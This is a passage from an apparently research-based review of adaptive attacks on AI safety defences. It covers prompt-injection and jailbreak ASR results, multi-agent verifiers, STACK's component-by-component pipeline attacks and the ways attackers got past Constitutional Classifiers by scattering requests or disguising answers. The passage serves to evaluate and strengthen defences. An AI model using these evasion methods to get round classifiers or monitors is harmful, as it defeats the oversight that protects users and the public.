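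Evaluators of image classifiers could use simple programs that needed little compute and found adversarial images far more reliably than people could. Researchers hoped to do the same for language models, but text is harder to search because changing one word can alter a model's response unpredictably. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people often do better. Many developers therefore went back to static prompts or ran generic attacks with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the way researchers evaluated image classifiers a decade ago.

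### How does an iterative attack work?

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch.

The scoring step matters a great deal because if the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, all failures look the same and the loop becomes little better than random guessing. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model read the target's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. A verifier that always returned the same refusal would presumably give such a model less information for rating attempts.

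The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, search or human judgement. These methods differ in the access they require and in cost.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weights | About 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Reinforcement learning | Query access, a numerical score and an attacker model that can be trained | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case |
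| Search | Query access, useful feedback and a capable model to write candidates | Up to 800 queries for each scenario |
| Human | People with time, skill and a way to see the result | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

Gradient methods use the most detailed information, but Nasr and colleagues still consider them unreliable for text. Zhan and colleagues did succeed with them against eight defences on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, with an ASR above 50% in every case. Their attacks on detectors are the most relevant to verifiers because they optimised one text both to redirect the agent and to evade the detector. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

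In reinforcement learning, the attacker model is trained with rewards for successful attempts, and its progress can be sudden. Nasr and colleagues' attacker at first achieved almost nothing against Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a secret phrase. Midway through training, the attacker found a few partly successful texts and quickly improved them. An evaluator who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

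A trained attacker can also reach a high ASR with a narrow set of strategies, so a high ASR does not show that it has explored many different weaknesses. He et al. compared two reinforcement-learning attackers while developing PIPETTE. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to resist each attacker's successful attacks. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. He et al. attribute part of this difference to PISmith applying similar strategies to more tasks.

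### What happened when Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences?

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have an ASR near zero. For each one, they picked the attack method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective instruction found by automated optimisation. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the target model to resist attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a hidden test.

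Reinforcement learning achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. The search attack reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported an ASR of 2% under static attacks. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

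They tested the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks such as handling email while reading material that may contain injected instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's standard static attack with the search attack on two target models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search ASR | GPT-5 Mini, static ASR | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR |
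|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Such a test can be misleading. In the static results, GPT-5 Mini had an ASR of 0% with each of these defences, but also with no defence at all.

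Nasr and colleagues report an ASR above 90% for most of the 12 defences. This is accurate for the best attack on each defence, but no defence in the table had an ASR above 81% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to close the gap, but they have not demonstrated this.

### How well did the detectors do?

Of the defences, the four detectors most resemble a multi-agent safety verifier, because each is a separate component that decides whether something may pass. The paper's text gives an ASR above 90% for three of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its detailed results list 94% for PromptGuard and exactly 90% for Protect AI and Model Armor.

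PIGuard resisted the search attack best, lowering its ASR by 26 to 39 percentage points on each of the four target models compared with no defence. But it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left Gemini's completion rate almost unchanged at 72%, but barely reduced the ASR. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if developers adjusted them to an acceptable false positive rate.

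After each attempt, the search also received the detector's decision and confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. The score made it possible to measure progress between attempts. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can see the detector's outputs, and they may overstate the success of one who sees only refusals.

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard also differ from a multi-agent safety verifier because they are small classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions and can't weigh a request's purpose against the answer it produced. Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking detectors does not solve the problem, but their detailed AgentDojo results cover only one detector at a time. Their closest test of a layered defence put a detector in front of a model trained with MetaSecAlign. The ASR was 96% for the model alone, 95% with PromptGuard, 94% with Protect AI, 82%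 with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the 12 defences by these scores. They tested each defence in isolation, using different benchmarks and attack methods. They also left out designs in which an agent settles on its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results show that many published evaluations were too weak, but not that every possible defence fails.

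### What did human attackers add?

The human contest consisted of 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote texts for an agent to encounter during its task, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They had no knowledge of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

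The contest also shows why the unit used to calculate an ASR matters. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. An attacker needs only one success, and participants found 69 successful injections against MELON across all the models in the contest, so the per-submission rate makes MELON look stronger than it is.

Success rates per submission can be misleading in other ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. It is more likely that different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges, so these figures are a poor measure of the defence.

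### Does feedback matter, or only the number of attempts?

Jain and colleagues tested whether learning from failures helps an iterative attacker beyond the benefit of simply trying many times. They used 21 scenarios in which one model guards information or makes a decision and another tries to manipulate the first. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses, but the defender had no memory of previous rounds.

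Jain and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini after the first round. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising.

Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their previous attempts and the defender's replies. With the same number of attempts but without this history, they succeeded in none of 36. The sample is small, and the true success rate without history could be as high as about 10%, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It suggests that the attackers needed to learn from their failures.

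Memory helps defenders too. In a separate test, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender had access to earlier rounds. A verifier that assesses each exchange separately cannot detect that the same person has sent 14 variations of a rejected request.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them three times against each model. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the original defender but only 12% against a different one. A static test built from prompts that defeated other systems may therefore miss a new system's vulnerability to an attacker who adapts to it. Practising on a copy of a verifier may also help an attacker less if the copy uses different models.

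The results also depended on the choice of attacker. The attack success rate against Opus was 14.3% when Opus was also the attacker, but only 2.9% when GPT-5.4 was. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost. Jain and colleagues note that attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so testing with them does not replace testing with human attackers.

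### Can a defence survive an attacker who reads its reasoning?

PIPES offers more encouraging evidence for defences that use language models as checkers. It protects AI agents from false or manipulative information in the data their tools return. Before the agent sees the data, a language model checks whether each part stays within its expected role and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a seller's text may describe the product but may not change the platform's customer rating. In the experiments, PIPES removed any part that failed either check.

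Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker unusually detailed feedback. After each failed attempt, it received the agent's reasoning and planned actions, and the defence's reasoning, verdicts and removals. It could then revise the text, with a limit of ten attempts. The researchers ran a new attack against each defence instead of reusing the texts that had worked on an undefended agent.

Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 84.7% against agents running on Gemma 4 31B and 21.6% against those running on GPT-5.6 Luna. With PIPES, these rates fell to 2.3% and 1.1%. The agents also completed ordinary tasks slightly better with PIPES than without it, so the reduction did not come from blocking large amounts of useful data.

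Kariyappa and colleagues also tested an action guardrail, a single language model that allows or denies each action the agent proposes. This is closer to a verifier than PIPES is. On Gemma, it reduced the average ASR to about 21% but lowered the average score on ordinary tasks from 90.6% to about 82%. Both defences used the same underlying model, so the difference probably lies in what they checked. The guardrail had to judge whether an action was justified after the agent had already accepted the false information, while PIPES checked the information first and had explicit rules about who could assert what.

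The limit of ten attempts is the main reason for caution. When Nasr and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo, the median successful search needed at least 13 queries for every pairing of defence and target model. An attacker limited to ten would have missed more than half of those successes, although the PIPES attacker received better feedback and might have needed fewer attempts. Kariyappa and colleagues also used Gemma 4 31B for both the attacker and the defence, and a stronger attacker might find weaknesses that Gemma could not. They let the attacker alter only one part of the data and leave coordinated changes to several parts for future work.

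### How strong was the attacker?

A low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. For example, on AgentDojo, a search attack by Nasr et al. had an ASR of 96% against a 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign model, while the same type of search by He et al. had an ASR of only 12.5% against an 8-billion-parameter version.

The smaller model was not necessarily more secure. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, while He and colleagues allowed 248 attempts and used a 4-billion-parameter model to write them. The smaller target may also have been unable to carry out some of the injected tasks, since the search succeeded against its undefended counterpart only 17.5% of the time.

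He and colleagues therefore compare PIPETTE only with defences on the same underlying model. Their strongest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B, because the search could break that model before PIPETTE training, with an ASR of 92.5%. After training, the ASR was 10%. They acknowledge that a larger budget could raise this figure, and that they tested only 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks, so each success changed the result by 2.5 percentage points.

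## How did one verifier fare against an attacker who knew its structure?

Thota and colleagues built a verifier from a group of analysts and a final judge, a design that the adaptive tests described so far did not include. They tested it against an attacker who knew which components it had. By their count, the verifier let through 7.3% of the attacks, compared with 21.9% for a single agent running on the same model, and it also blocked fewer legitimate requests. But the attacker had only one try at each request, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

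### How does the verifier work?

The verifier consists of a Safety Analyst, a Task Analyst and a Judge. In the main experiments, all three are instances of Gemini-3-Flash with different instructions. Each reads the prompt and the answer.

The Safety Analyst is supposed to consider how much the answer would help someone cause harm, and to ignore words that merely sound alarming.

The Task Analyst assesses what the user is trying to do and sorts the request into one of five types: creating new content, transforming existing content, giving step-by-step instructions, answering within a fictional or professional context, and building towards a goal over several turns. The type alone doesn't determine whether an exchange is safe. For example, a translation of a dangerous document is as dangerous as the original.

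In the first round, each analyst assesses the exchange separately. In the second, each reads the other's assessment and may revise its own. The Judge then reads both rounds and decides. Thota and colleagues describe two rules for resolving conflicts. Seriously harmful, usable content in the answer outweighs an innocent-looking task, and a clearly legitimate task outweighs a warning based only on surface features. The second rule would help the office manager who wants a phishing lesson, but it also gives attackers a reason to pose as that manager.

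Thota and colleagues say they stop after two rounds because further rounds barely improve accuracy and add 33% to the running time. The results they cite cover only one-round and two-round versions, so readers can't check the claim.

The full verifier takes 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens per exchange, about twice as much as a single agent that reasons step by step (1.43 seconds and 920 tokens). Thota and colleagues therefore recommend the verifier as a second check on uncertain or high-risk exchanges.

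### How did it do on static tests?

Thota and colleagues first ran the verifier on 18 existing datasets covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, phishing, malicious code and other harmful content. Its average F1 score was 0.953, against 0.872 for the single agent with step-by-step reasoning. The verifier also beat the strongest competitor in each category, by margins ranging from 2.3 points for phishing to 8.8 points for prompt injection. The competitors were specialised defences for jailbreaks, prompt injection and phishing, guard classifiers for other harmful content, and the single agent itself for malicious code.

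The verifier's false positive rate (FPR) averaged 6.2% on three collections of legitimate requests that look dangerous, compared with 11.6% for the single agent. The verifier also had fewer misses, so greater strictness cannot explain its advantage.

Another experiment varied the components' input. For prompt injection, the F1 score was 0.846 with only the prompt, 0.811 with only the answer and 0.934 with both. Using both also gave the best score in the other four categories. Thota and colleagues did not repeat this comparison under adaptive attack, when the prompt is more likely to be misleading.

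Thota and colleagues say they drew 8,000 test examples from each dataset, half safe and half unsafe. But they also say that JailbreakBench has only 200 examples, and that AdvBench and StrongREJECT have 520 and 313 prompts, all harmful. Either some examples were repeated or came from elsewhere, or the figure of 8,000 does not apply to every dataset.

### What did the attacker know and do?

The attacker knew that one analyst assessed intent, another assessed harm, and a judge resolved their disagreements. It did not know their instructions or see their assessments, reasoning or weights. Thota and colleagues consider this level of knowledge realistic for an outsider who uses a product built on a language model.

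GPT-5-Mini reworded up to 500 harmful requests from each dataset so that they appeared to have a legitimate purpose but kept their harmful aim. This produced 8,413 attack prompts. GPT-5-Mini was chosen because it comes from a different model family than the verifier's Gemini-3-Flash. The target model then answered the prompts, and each defence assessed the resulting exchanges.

Such a test is fair only if the reworded requests are still harmful, so a separate language model compared each one with its original. It checked that the aim and threat category had not changed, that the stated purpose looked benign, and that the new version added no procedural detail. When a request failed, GPT-5-Mini reworded it once more, and Thota and colleagues excluded it if it failed again.

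Two authors also checked 1,000 of the prompts by hand, 200 from each category. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The checking model matched their final labels 91.7% of the time. Thota and colleagues do not report what kinds of errors made up the other 8.3%. If the model passed many requests that had lost their harmful aim, those requests would have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for every defence.

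The total of 8,413 is exactly the sum of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, StrongREJECT's 313, and 500 from each of the other 16 datasets. So either no request failed the check twice, or 8,413 is the number before exclusions.

The attack made little use of the attacker's knowledge of the verifier's structure. It used a false purpose to target the Task Analyst, but an attacker who knew nothing about this verifier might do the same, because a false purpose could mislead any filter that reads the prompt. Thota and colleagues did not design a separate attack on the Safety Analyst.

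They did design an attack against the Judge, in which the prompts contained extra justification meant to sway the final decision when the analysts disagreed.

### What were the results?

The table gives the ASR for the full verifier and for the single agent with step-by-step reasoning. The category figures for the static test and the first attack are averages of the published per-dataset results. The bottom row gives the overall averages that Thota and colleagues report.

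| Category | Verifier, static | Verifier, reworded | Verifier, aimed at Judge | Single agent, static | Single agent, reworded | Single agent, aimed at Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 3.9% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 12.4% | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| Prompt injection | 5.8% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Phishing | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16.8% | 19.3% |
| Malicious code | 5.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 14.7% | 25.7% | 29.4% |
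| Other harmful content | 3.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| Reported average | 4.1% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 12.8% | 21.9% | 24.1% |

The verifier had a much lower ASR than the single agent in every category and under both attacks. With thousands of prompts, chance could not plausibly explain a gap between 7.3% and 21.9%. The reworded prompts were harder to defend against than the originals, since the ASR rose on all 18 datasets for both defences.

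In the adaptive test, Thota and colleagues compared the verifier only with its own variants and a single agent. They did not run the reworded prompts against AutoDefense, the guard classifiers or the other outside defences from the static test, so the experiment doesn't show how those would have compared. The adaptive results also cover only Gemini-3-Flash. On static tests, they tried the verifier with three other models, and the smallest, LLaMA-3-8B, had a lower F1 score than Gemini-3-Flash on every dataset.

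The denominator of these percentages is not entirely clear. Thota and colleagues define the ASR under attack as the fraction of unsafe exchanges in which the target model produces harmful content and the verifier allows it. "Unsafe exchanges" could mean all the attack prompts, including those the target model refused, or only the harmful answers, which would make the ASR a miss rate.

With 500 prompts, each success adds 0.2% to the ASR, so the ASR must be a multiple of 0.2%. For nine of the 16 datasets that apparently supplied 500 prompts, the reported ASR is not a multiple of 0.2%. AgentDojo's 9.3%, for example, would be 46.5 successes. Thota and colleagues may have calculated the ASR as a percentage of harmful answers only, or averaged several runs, but they report neither the number of harmful answers nor any repeated runs. If they used only harmful answers, the attacker's success rate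 across all prompts would be lower than 7.3% to the extent that the target model refused.

### Did the verifier degrade more gracefully?

Thota and colleagues conclude that the full verifier "degrades more gracefully" than the single agent. This is true in percentage points, since the full verifier's ASR rose by 3.2 points, from 4.1% to 7.3%, and the single agent's by 9.1, from 12.8% to 21.9%.

In relative terms, the adaptive attack weakened the verifier about as much as the single agent. The verifier's ASR was 1.78 times as high on the reworded prompts as on the static test, and the single agent's was 1.71 times as high. The verifier therefore kept nearly the same lead, letting through 68% fewer attacks than the single agent on the static test and 67% fewer on the reworded prompts.

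Even the small difference between 1.78 and 1.71 comes mostly from inconsistent averaging. The verifier's static figure of 4.1% matches an average taken within each category and then across the five categories, while the single agent's 12.8% is the plain average over the 18 datasets. When both are averaged over datasets, the verifier's ASR rises from 4.3% to 7.5% and the single agent's from 12.8% to 22.3%, a ratio of 1.74 in both cases. The verifier's ASR grew by a larger factor than the single agent's on nine datasets and by a smaller factor on the other nine.

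An operator who expects a certain number of attacks can use the percentage-point rise to estimate how many more will succeed. The ratio is a better measure of whether the design resists adaptation, because a defence that starts with few failures has less room to add them in absolute terms. Measured by the ratio, the reworded prompts weakened the verifier as much as they weakened the single agent. The largest proportional rise was on phishing, where the verifier had its best static result. Its ASR there more than doubled, from 1.9% to 4.4%, while the single agent's rose from 8.7% to 16.8%.

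The static baseline is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of components, Thota and colleagues report that the full verifier caught 91.8% of unsafe examples. It therefore missed 8.2%, twice the static ASR of 4.1%. If the baseline were 8.2%, the verifier would have done slightly better under attack than without it, while the single agent's rate would have risen from 15.9% to 21.9%. An attack is unlikely to help the defence, so the two static figures probably measure different things. The 8.2% may include requests that the target model refused, which the verifier could allow without harm. Thota and colleagues do not explain the difference.

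The static ASRs for all five jailbreak datasets and the phishing dataset are also odd, because each adds up to exactly 1 with the corresponding F1 score. On JailbreakBench, for instance, the two are 0.038 and 0.962. This happens only when a defence produces as many false alarms as misses, which could occur by chance on one dataset but is unlikely to occur to three decimal places on six. Until someone can inspect the underlying counts, the ratio between static and adaptive results deserves less confidence than the verifier's lower ASR under attack.

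### What did each component contribute?

Thota and colleagues also ran the reworded prompts against each analyst alone and against simpler ways of combining the analysts. The table compares those results with each arrangement's miss rate on the static test, which is the share of unsafe examples the arrangement failed to catch.

| Arrangement | Static miss rate | FPR | ASR, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
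| Task Analyst only | 22.1% | 10.8% | 28.6% |
| Safety Analyst only | 10.9% | 17.2% | 16.4% |
| Single agent | 17.9% | 13.7% | 24.6% |
| Single agent, step-by-step reasoning | 15.9% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Block if either analyst flags | 5.9% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Block only if both analysts flag | 29.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Majority vote | 13.3% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Full design, one round | 11.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
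| Full design, two rounds | 8.2% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

The Task Analyst did worst, as one would expect when the prompts misrepresent the user's purpose. The Safety Analyst did better because it focuses on the answer. It had a lower ASR than the single agent with step-by-step reasoning, which was told to consider intent and harm together. Part of the full verifier's strength against this attack may come from a component that focuses on harm in the answer, although that component alone blocked 17.2% of legitimate requests.

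Blocking whenever either analyst objected brought the attack success rate down to 9.6%, not far above the full verifier's 7.3%. But this rule had a false positive rate of 22.1%, compared with 6.2% for the full verifier. On these figures, most of the protection came from checking intent and harm separately, while the discussion and the Judge mainly prevented false alarms.

The full verifier's lower ASR is nevertheless surprising. If the Judge only chose between the analysts' original verdicts, it could never block an exchange that both had passed, so it would miss at least as much as the block-if-any rule. In the static test, the full verifier did miss more, at 8.2% compared with 5.9% for the block-if-any rule. The order reversed under attack, so either the second round or the Judge must have caught some harmful answers that both analysts would have passed alone, or the figures are not comparable.

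### Do the component figures add up?

The analysts' separate results give a rough idea of whether they make the same mistakes. If the ASRs of 28.6% and 16.4% are miss rates and the analysts' errors are independent, both should miss 0.286 × 0.164 = 4.7% of harmful answers. The reported figure for the block-if-any rule is about twice that, 9.6%, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29 under the two-component formula given earlier.

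That would be a moderately good result for separate roles. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges trained from one model to do the same job, and these two analysts also share a model. But the estimate depends on which prompts the ASR is calculated over. If it is a fraction of all prompts, and the target model gave a harmful answer to only half of them, independent errors would produce a block-if-any ASR of 9.4%. The reported 9.6% would then imply almost no correlation.

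The 24.1% ASR reported for the block-if-all rule is harder to accept. Under this rule, one "safe" verdict lets an exchange through, so every attack that gets past the Task Analyst succeeds, and the ASR cannot be lower than that analyst's own 28.6%. This limit holds whether or not the analysts' errors are independent and whether or not refused prompts are included.

An attack that fools both analysts succeeds under both rules, and an attack that fools only one succeeds only under block-if-all. The ASRs for the two rules must therefore add up to the same total as the analysts' separate ASRs. But the analysts' ASRs add up to 45.0%, and the rules' ASRs add up to 33.7%. If the other three numbers are right, the ASR for block-if-all should be 35.4%.

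The same check on the static test gives 33.0% for the analysts and 35.5% for the rules, a much smaller mismatch. Slightly different verdicts from rerunning the models might explain a small gap, but they should not shift the totals by 11 points across 8,413 prompts.

The paper does not explain this. Thota and colleagues may have applied the rules after the analysts had read each other's assessments. The analysts' verdicts would then differ from those they gave alone, and there would be no contradiction. But the table would not isolate the effect of the combining rule, because the discussion would also have influenced the results. Claims about why the full verifier does better than the single agent depend on these figures, though the comparison itself does not.

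### Do the analysts really start independently?

Thota and colleagues call it critical to keep the analysts separate in the first round. They argue that this stops a misleading prompt from affecting the assessment of harm and a harmful answer from affecting the assessment of intent.

In the appendix, the Safety Analyst appears to go first and the Task Analyst to respond, whereas the main text describes their assessments as simultaneous and independent. Under the published instructions, the Task Analyst evaluates the prompt, the answer and the Safety Analyst's analysis. In the sample conversation, the Task Analyst begins its first turn by referring to the Safety Analyst's evaluation and then agrees with it.

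If the experiments used the procedure in the appendix, an early mistake could spread. If the Safety Analyst wrongly passed an answer, the Task Analyst would receive a reassuring assessment before making its own. A correct warning could also help the Task Analyst recognize a false purpose. The sample conversation doesn't show which happens more often, because its three components agree throughout.

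Even strict separation in the first round would not fully protect the Safety Analyst from a misleading prompt, because the Safety Analyst reads the prompt. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* suggests that this may matter, since in its experiment on AI agents, reframing the task swayed only the judge that read the agent's record. A useful further test would run the reworded prompts again, hiding them from the Safety Analyst but not from the other two components.

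The appendix differs from the main text in other ways. According to the main text, the Task Analyst uses five types of request and looks for specific ways of disguising intent. The instructions published in the appendix include only two types, creating new content and transforming existing content, and don't cover disguise. The main text also says the Judge has explicit rules for resolving conflicts, but the published instructions only tell it to consider the whole discussion and pay special attention to the type of task.

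Thota and colleagues say that the appendix contains the full instructions, but there they describe the instructions as representative of one threat category and add that only the Safety Analyst's criteria change between categories. The experiments may have used longer instructions than those published. If they used the published ones, the Task Analyst may have done badly partly because it wasn't told to expect disguised requests, and better instructions might lower its ASR of 28.6%.

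The instructions are published, so anyone attacking a product that used them would know more than the attacker in the experiment did.

### What would a persistent attacker add?

The attack was architecture-aware but not iterative. GPT-5-Mini reworded each request without seeing how the verifier responded. Requests were retried only if they failed the validity check, which did not depend on whether the attack worked. The experiment included no human attackers and no search for the wording most likely to succeed.

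The reported 7.3% is therefore the success rate of a single, fairly generic rewording by a small model, not of a long search like the one Nasr and colleagues ran.

A test of another defence gives some idea of how much feedback and repeated attempts can help an attacker. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports a test of a prompt-injection defence for medical AI systems, using Qwen3.8-27B and 100 medical exam questions. Three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, each aimed at one of its steps, succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker that rewrote its text after each answer, up to five times, succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

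Iteration doesn't account for all of that difference, because the iterative attacks were stronger even without the defence. They succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% for the attacks aimed at the defence's steps. The study also did not run the same attack with and without feedback. Still, the defence would have looked far more secure if its developers had stopped testing after the first three attacks.

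These figures can't predict how Thota and colleagues' verifier would fare, because the two defences do different jobs. A persistent attacker might find wordings that reliably mislead the Task Analyst and still fail because the Safety Analyst recognises the harmful answer. Or the attacker might find a weakness that all three instances of Gemini-3-Flash share. The experiment doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

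No independent group appears to have published a replication of the test or a reply to it. Thota and colleagues did not release the reworded prompts, understandably given their purpose, so another group would have to create its own. Publishing only the verdicts, without prompts or answers, would resolve most of the contradictions in the tables.

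## What weaknesses remain when every component works as intended?

Even if every component of a multi-agent safety verifier does its job, the way the operator connects the components can leave two weaknesses. Refusals can help an attacker work out which component to target next. Harm can also get past the verifier when no component sees enough of the attacker's activity to recognise it.

### What can a refusal reveal?

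*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) studied what attackers can learn from safeguard pipelines, which it defines as wrappers around a target model. In its experiments, an input classifier scores the prompt from 0 to 1 and an output classifier does the same for the answer. The user receives the answer only if both scores are below their thresholds (a block-if-any rule).

A refusal that reveals which component caused it lets an attacker work on fooling the components one at a time. Similarly, a thief might need up to 1,000 tries to open a combination lock with three wheels of ten digits, but at most 30 if the lock clicked whenever a wheel reached the right digit.

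McKenzie and colleagues describe an attacker's access along two axes. The first, separability, is how far the attacker can deal with the pipeline's components individually. In a separable pipeline, the attacker can query each component directly, for instance because the developer also offers the input classifier as a moderation service. In a semi-separable pipeline, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline but can see which component blocked a prompt. In an inseparable one, the attacker can see only that the pipeline blocked the prompt. The second axis, opacity, is whether the attacker has a component's weights or sees only its yes-or-no decisions.

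McKenzie and colleagues placed small open-weight classifiers around Qwen3-14B and set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of benign queries. They call this rate impractically high for most applications, so the test favoured the defence. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, even though ShieldGemma was built on the same base model and trained specifically for safety.

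The Gemma 2 pipeline cut the ASR of standard attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no legitimate use. An attack built to get past the components one by one reached an ASR of 71%, or 33% when McKenzie and colleagues developed it without access to the target pipeline. The pipeline still offered some protection, since 71% was lower than the best standard attack's ASR against the model alone.

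### How can an operator reveal less?

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell from the wording whether a classifier or the target model refused. One way is to have the target model write every refusal. When they wrote, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a query, and outsiders could infer this for GPT-5.

They also recommend running every stage even after an early component has flagged the prompt, because a fast refusal would otherwise point to an early stage. Matching the wording of refusals is not enough in AegisLLM, for example. Its stock refusals look the same whichever filter triggers them, but the second filter can trigger one only after the target model has written an answer, so the delay could show which filter was responsible.

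Their remaining advice is meant to stop attackers from practising on a substitute. Operators should keep their components private and not release close relatives of them as open-weight models or moderation services. They should also make the components distinct from public models, for example by training them on private data, because an attack developed on one model is less likely to work on a very different one. Many published verifiers meet neither condition. Hu and Qu's panel consists entirely of open-weight models, and Thota and colleagues' verifier runs on a commercial model that anyone can query.

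The 33% result gives a rough idea of what these measures could achieve. The attacker in that test couldn't see which component flagged a prompt and had to prepare on a different pipeline, but still succeeded about one time in three. The drawbacks are that running every stage uses computing power on prompts that will be blocked anyway, and that a uniform refusal gives the office manager with the phishing lesson no hint about what went wrong.

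### Should a component see the prompt and the answer together?

McKenzie and colleagues deliberately left out classifiers that read the prompt along with the answer, reasoning that a prompt which fools the input classifier might fool these too. Anthropic also kept the prompt and answer separate at first, but later changed its mind.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws, and they found one universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works across many queries.

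*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes further tests that exposed two gaps between the classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through benign material so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also get the target model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. A classifier that receives only the answer can't detect this, however accurate it is.

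The disguises made the target model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This partly supports the idea that a harmful answer is hard to hide because it has to remain useful. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

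Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the target model is still writing. Used alone, it would have cost 50% more than the first version, so Anthropic added a cheap first stage. A probe of the target model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights and blocks the exchange if the total is too high. A refusal therefore doesn't show which component's score led to it. A multi-agent safety verifier with a final judge could have the same advantage, provided the operator keeps the analysts' assessments hidden.

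Anthropic red-teamed each version by paying people to attack it. The attackers sought answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with a detail score at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to first version | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
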